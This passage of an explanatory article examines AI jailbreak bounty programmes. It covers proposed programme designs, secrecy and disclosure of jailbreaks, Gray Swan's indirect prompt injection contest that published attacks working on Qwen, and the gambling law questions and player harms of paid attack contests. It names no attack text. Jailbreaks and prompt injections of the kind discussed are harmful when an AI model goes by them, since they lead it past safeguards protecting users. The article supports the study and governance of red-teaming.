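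Rethink Priorities concluded that bounties were worth trialling, but was unsure whether they would remain beneficial as models became more capable. It recommended reviewing their safety every year and stopping them if they became too dangerous. It proposed three kinds of programme and ranked them by preference.

| | Independent organiser | AI company with a judging panel | Vetted attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
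| What wins a prize | Dangerous abilities that earlier testers had not found | Issues that experts think deserve attention, or behaviour that the developer tried to prevent | A broad range of findings |
| Who can take part | The public | The public | About 20 invited people |
| Access | Public version | Public version | Private version or extra tools |
| Largest prize | $1 million | $10,000 | $100,000 |
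| Expected spending on prizes | $500,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |

The independent programme could attract skilled people with large prizes and precise criteria, and the organiser would publish findings unless they were dangerous. But it would also invite the public to look for the abilities that Rethink Priorities worries about. The report says that, at some point, such a public search may become more dangerous than a professional audit.

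That concern is stronger now because models are much more capable than in 2023. For their biology bounties, OpenAI and Anthropic have chosen something closer to the third programme, with selected participants and strict secrecy. Vetting reduces the risk that someone will misuse a discovery, but giving participants more access than the public makes a leak by one of them more damaging.

### Findings that others never hear about

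Keeping jailbreaks secret protects people from dangerous instructions, but it can also leave other developers' users exposed. Under Anthropic's terms, participants may say publicly that the programme exists and that they take part, but they may not disclose any jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it. Anthropic may use, share and publish their submissions indefinitely.

Under Anthropic's scheme, the finder of a jailbreak can't warn other developers without Anthropic's consent, though Anthropic could warn them itself. This is a problem because a jailbreak may also work on other companies' models, as Zou found with attacks on agents.

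Anthropic has good reason to keep its test questions secret, because they concern biological threats. It could still let finders report an attack privately to other affected developers once it has had, say, 30 days to respond. Each extra recipient would increase the chance of a leak, so these reports would work best if they went through a government institute or another organisation that already handles such material.

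Rethink Priorities points out that people who would have posted a worrying result online may submit it privately instead, so policymakers and the public never see it. OpenAI's 2022 ChatGPT Feedback Contest attracted 1,500 entries and awarded 20 prizes of $500 in OpenAI credits. OpenAI had not released the entries when Rethink Priorities wrote its report. The report recommends publishing submissions by default and having the judges explain publicly why they withhold any.

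In May 2025, Anthropic also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks that people had found on public forums, according to its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. If a company paid for such reports, somebody could post a jailbreak under one name and claim the money under another.

Gray Swan's contest on indirect prompt injection compromised between secrecy and publication. Each participating AI company received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The British and American government institutes received all the attacks. The organisers also published 95 attacks that worked on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, but not on any of the closed models that they tested.

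The choice protected customers of the closed models, including customers of the companies that helped with the contest, but not Qwen's users. Researchers need examples to study, but publishing attacks that worked only on an outdated model would have put fewer people at risk.

### When a contest resembles gambling

Charging for attempts can create legal problems as well as bad incentives. In the United States, the usual test for a lottery is whether people pay to take part (lawyers call this "consideration"), can win a prize, and win by chance. A promotion that lacks any one of these elements usually falls outside the lottery laws.

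Most games involve some chance, and states differ on how much they allow. Many look at whether chance or skill matters more to the result, while some are stricter. Britain's Gambling Act 2005 counts a game that combines chance and skill as a game of chance. An organiser that accepts players from many places may therefore have to satisfy several tests.

Freysa and King Arthur both had payments and prizes, so the harder element to judge is chance. Writing a good attack takes skill, but language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same message can fail once and then succeed. Someone who pays to send the same message repeatedly is in effect buying lottery tickets. If the message works 2 per cent of the time, sending it 50 times gives a 64 per cent chance of winning.

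An organiser can reduce the role of chance by running each message ten times and paying only if it works at least five times. A message that works 2 per cent of the time would then win less than once in a million submissions, while one that works 80 per cent of the time would win on more than 99 per cent of them. Repeated runs also give the sponsor a more useful finding, but each submission costs ten times as much to run, and a rival could still win first.

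Making entry free is simpler. CrowdStrike, a security company, ran a $100,000 AI security challenge in September 2026 with the notice "no purchase necessary". Participants had to be adults where they lived, and the challenge was void where the law prohibited it. Free entry does not settle every legal question. Gray Swan's terms, for instance, make winners responsible for checking whether they may accept a prize in their own country.

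Paid contests can hurt players even where they are legal. More than 99.9 per cent of King Arthur's participants won nothing, though the average player probably spent less than $3, a small loss. The danger is greater for someone who keeps paying because they believe the next attempt will work. Freysa's last messages cost more than $400 each.

An organiser that wants to protect these players could limit how much each person can spend and show the break-even probability before every attempt. It should also say what share of the fees it keeps. The spending limit would be the most useful measure, but it would reduce the organiser's income, and determined players could get around it with a second account.
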